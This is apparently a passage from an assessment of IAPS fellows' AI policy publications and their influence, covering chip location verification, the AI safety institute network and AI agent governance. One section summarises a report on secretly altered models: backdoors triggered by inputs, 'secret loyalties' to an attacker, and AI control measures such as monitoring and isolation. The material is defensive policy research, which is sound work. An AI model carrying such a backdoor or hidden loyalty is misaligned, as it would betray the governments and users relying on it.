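| Sumaya Nur Adan (2024) | *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* | Oliver Guest, Renan Araujo | Autumn 2024, before 20 November | IAPS | IAPS describes it as her fellowship work |
| Tao Burga (2024) | *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* | Tim Fist, Vivek Chilukuri | 11 December 2024 | CNAS | Note in the paper |
| Christopher Covino (2024) | *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* | None | By early 2025 | CEPA | Byline, and IAPS's cohort report |
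| Rida Fayyaz (2024) | *AI Agent Governance* | Jam Kraprayoon, Zoe Williams | April 2025 | IAPS | Probable, from the subject |
| Dave Banerjee (2025) | *AI Integrity* | Onni Aarne | 2026 | IAPS | IAPS describes it as his fellowship work |

These five are a minimum. IAPS's current research list gives titles and summaries without authors, so it may include other work by fellows.

At least three of the five publications came out after the fellowship ended. Burga's paper appeared two months after the 2024 round closed, and the guide to agents six months after. *AI Integrity* came out at least ten weeks after the 2025 round, since it cites a paper from 3 February 2026.

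### Controls built into AI chips

Burga and his co-authors asked how the US could stop the misuse of advanced AI chips without restricting sales to more and more countries. Once a chip is abroad, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who has it. Exporters check buyers against a government blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it. CNAS cites a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

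Because officials cannot tell honest buyers from smugglers, they apply the controls to everyone. That burdens legitimate customers and gives foreign firms a reason to avoid American parts.

The paper proposes using hardware-enabled mechanisms to make the controls more precise. With location verification, servers at known places exchange signals with a chip. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Officials could confirm that a chip was not in China without learning exactly where it was. Another mechanism would limit high-speed connections between chips, so that a buyer could not combine thousands of them to train a frontier model. A third would require owners to renew a licence to keep each chip running.

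The most distinctive of the three recommendations is conditional export licensing. For countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, the Commerce Department would normally approve sales of chips with secure location verification and refuse sales of those without it. Chipmakers would then have a commercial reason to add the feature. The other two recommendations are federal money for research and common standards for hardware security.

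Their strongest argument is for location verification, which they believe the industry could introduce soon. They cite an estimate that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million. The more ambitious mechanisms need much stronger protection. As CNAS acknowledges, companies do not usually design such features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip, and a smuggling network may be such an attacker.

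There is also a commercial objection. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, warns that built-in enforcement could drive buyers to foreign chipmakers. Burga and his co-authors expect well-designed mechanisms to do the reverse, because narrower controls would give foreign firms less reason to avoid American technology. Both could be right, since a location check may appeal to buyers who currently struggle to get a licence but offers little to those who can already buy freely.

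### Secret changes to AI models

Banerjee's report is about how a government that relies on AI can be confident that nobody has secretly altered its models. Banerjee and Aarne call this AI integrity. They argue that it gets less attention than keeping models running, which companies do anyway because outages cost them money, or protecting them from theft, for which RAND has already written a security framework.

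The paper distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might have a political bias, or a backdoor that makes it misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger. The most serious case is a secret loyalty, where the model works for the attacker's interests in all kinds of situations without a trigger. The paper treats bias as the least worrying form because ordinary tests can usually detect it. According to the paper, models at the time still lacked the awareness and agency for secret loyalties but might soon acquire them.

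Banerjee and Aarne propose four layers of defence:

- **Secure infrastructure.** Developers limit who can reach their systems, keep logs that nobody can alter and watch for threats from insiders.
- **Audits of training data.** Developers record where data came from and filter out suspicious material. The filters must be extremely accurate, and strict ones also throw away useful data.
- **Audits of the model.** Evaluators test its behaviour and examine its internal workings, at every stage of development. Behavioural tests alone are likely to miss a backdoor.
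- **AI control.** Organisations assume that a model may be compromised, so they monitor it, give it narrow tasks and isolate it from systems it could damage.

None of these is enough alone, and the authors consider all four underdeveloped. They mainly propose a programme of government-led exercises in which intelligence agencies would test developers' computer systems, while specialist firms would test the models, using separate test systems to avoid ruining a real training run. The precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a Pentagon exercise that exposed weak defences and helped bring about what became US Cyber Command.

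They also want voluntary standards from NIST with three levels of protection. The lowest would guard against groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and the highest against states able to deploy 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion. The Department of Homeland Security would run a centre where developers and security agencies shared information about threats. The White House had already called for such a centre for critical infrastructure, and they would extend it to AI developers. Federal research agencies would hire three programme managers to work on the unsolved technical problems.

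The report is detailed enough for an agency to act on, but it is careless in places. According to its summary, over 60% of federal employees use AI daily, but the main text's figure, 64% from a 2024 survey, covers those who use it daily or several times a week. The report also presents its plan as free of regulatory burdens, yet by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. Neither problem undermines the case for checking models that governments depend on.

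### Institutes, power grids and agents

Nur Adan and her co-authors wrote for the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20–21 November 2024. Ten members were due to attend, including the US, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but had not yet decided how the network would work. Adan and her co-authors advised it to concentrate on standards, sharing information and testing models. For standards, they suggested starting with the safety frameworks that AI companies had promised to publish, because governments did not yet agree on what a good framework should contain.

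Their main structural proposal was three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would vote and lead working groups. Countries new to the field would take part without a vote, and companies, academics and other observers would join particular projects. The tiers would let the network admit individual Chinese researchers or institutions even if the US and its allies refused to work with the Chinese government. They would also limit the influence of AI companies.

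The paper acknowledges that cooperation has drawbacks. If institutes share their test results widely, companies may be less willing to let them test models. Some results will also concern national security, and the paper suggests sharing those only among countries that already exchange intelligence.

Covino's article proposes that the AI industry regulate itself, as the US electricity industry partly does. Covino expects critics to worry about lax standards and industry capture, and he wants Congress to give oversight to a technically competent agency. He concedes that the electricity system took decades to develop, but thinks the stakes in AI are too high to wait for a perfect solution. The comparison is weak in one respect, because AI developers have less reason to police one another than power companies do. Power companies share a grid, so one company's failure can black out its neighbours,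 which gives each a strong reason to want the others to follow the rules.

The guide that Fayyaz co-wrote is more a survey than a proposal. According to IAPS, it covers what AI agents can do, the risks they add and the interventions that might reduce those risks.

### Who has used the work

*AI Integrity* has the clearest sign of outside use. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US technology policy think tank, uses the report's three kinds of subversion and points to its methods for evaluating models as a ready technical agenda.

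The foundation differs from Banerjee and Aarne on who should do the checking. Banerjee and Aarne give most of it to intelligence agencies, NIST and the Department of Homeland Security, all part of the executive branch. The foundation fears that the executive could want models that are secretly loyal to it. Developers depend on the executive for contracts and export licences, so they might do what they think it wants without explicit pressure. The foundation therefore wants Congress to create an independent evaluator, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress.

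The foundation built a new argument on the report, which is better evidence than a passing citation. However, the foundation does not mention Banerjee or the fellowship, and it already had some connection with IAPS. IAPS's *Research and News* includes an earlier blog post by Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Samuel Hammond of the foundation.

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a later policy paper from rebuilding.tech, makes a case against blanket bans similar to Burga's. Burga drew a map for the paper, so the similarity does not show that people unconnected to him had taken up the idea.

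Even if the International Network of AI Safety Institutes later did much of what the commentary Nur Adan co-wrote suggested, that would not show that delegates had relied on it. The network launched on 21 November with a mission statement (2024) that built on what its members had agreed in Seoul that May, and the commentary took its priorities from the areas agreed there. Delegates also had other advice, including CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), which made recommendations for the November meeting.

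### IAPS's claims of influence

IAPS makes larger claims for its own research. Its *2025 Year in Review* says that two bills incorporated its work, with the Chip Security Act drawing on its research on location verification and Stop Stealing Our Chips on its proposal for a whistleblower programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. IAPS also says the White House's AI Action Plan reflected its recommendations on location verification and research priorities.

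IAPS attributes these results to its research and its team, not to fellows. Burga's paper recommended location verification in December 2024, so he may have added to the case for the Chip Security Act, but he was one of several people making that case. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, proposed using chips' security features for governance in January 2024, six months before the first fellowship began, and IAPS has a separate paper on location verification. The whistleblower proposal matches none of the 2024 fellows' projects.

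The claims about the bills also come from IAPS alone. "Incorporating" could mean that a congressional office took a provision from an IAPS paper, or that it found support there for something it already planned to do. A statement from a bill's sponsor would help show which happened.

The review does include one publication with a fellow's name on it, the guide to agents. IAPS lists it among the year's achievements by "IAPS researchers", without mentioning Fayyaz. Readers can therefore see fellows' work in the institute's record without realising that the fellowship had any part in it.

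### Work that left no publication

Most of the 2024 projects have no known publication. IAPS gives no title or publisher for Christian Chung's work on federal purchasing, Vinay Hiremath's auditing framework, Ulysse Richard's study of confidence-building measures or Burga's literature review on AI and nuclear technology. Some may have appeared elsewhere, and others may have remained drafts or gone straight to officials.

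A few projects may appear in documents that do not name the fellow. Covino drafted recommendations on NIST AI 800-1, guidance on how developers should manage the misuse of their models, and IAPS submitted a response to the same draft. It is unclear how much of that response, if any, he wrote. Jamie Bernardi's project on giving defence agencies early access to AI models resembles the "differential access" strategy that IAPS published in 2025, which would give cyber defenders an advantage in access to AI. IAPS does not say whether one led to the other.

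The EU code of practice, which Amin Oueslati and Jonathan Schmidt worked on, poses the same problem on a larger scale. Comparing successive drafts shows what changed, but not whose comments led to the changes. Their work may have affected more companies than any of the five publications, or may have made no difference to the final text.

Fellows doing applied work leave even less of a public record. According to IAPS, Yvette Bourcicot, a 2026 fellow, worked with The Future Society on putting state AI safety laws into practice and on bringing senior figures together to develop tools and policy for AI verification. Officials may be willing to speak freely at such meetings only if nobody publishes what they say. IAPS could report how many briefings and workshops fellows held, and for what kind of audience, without revealing what was said.

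### How much of it was the fellow's work

Four of the five publications have co-authors, and none of the four lists each author's contributions. Burga's co-author Tim Fist had helped write *Secure, Governable Chips*, and CNAS describes the newer paper partly as a summary of earlier work. Burga may have drafted most of the newer paper or contributed a few sections. The collaboration may have been valuable to him either way, since Fist was already at the Institute for Progress, where Burga became a non-resident fellow.

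Fellows also help with papers they did not co-author. Burga and his co-authors thank four other 2024 fellows, Bernardi, Chung, Covino and Nur Adan, for their feedback. This is modest evidence that the fellows learned from one another.

*AI Integrity* probably dates partly from Banerjee's fellowship and partly from his time on the IAPS staff, but only he and IAPS know how much of the work he did in each period. He was an associate researcher at IAPS by the time the report came out. In their acknowledgements, Banerjee and Aarne thank Ashwin Acharya for encouraging them to start research in the area but do not mention the fellowship. A short note on each publication, saying what the fellow contributed and when, would let readers distinguish fellowship work from staff work.
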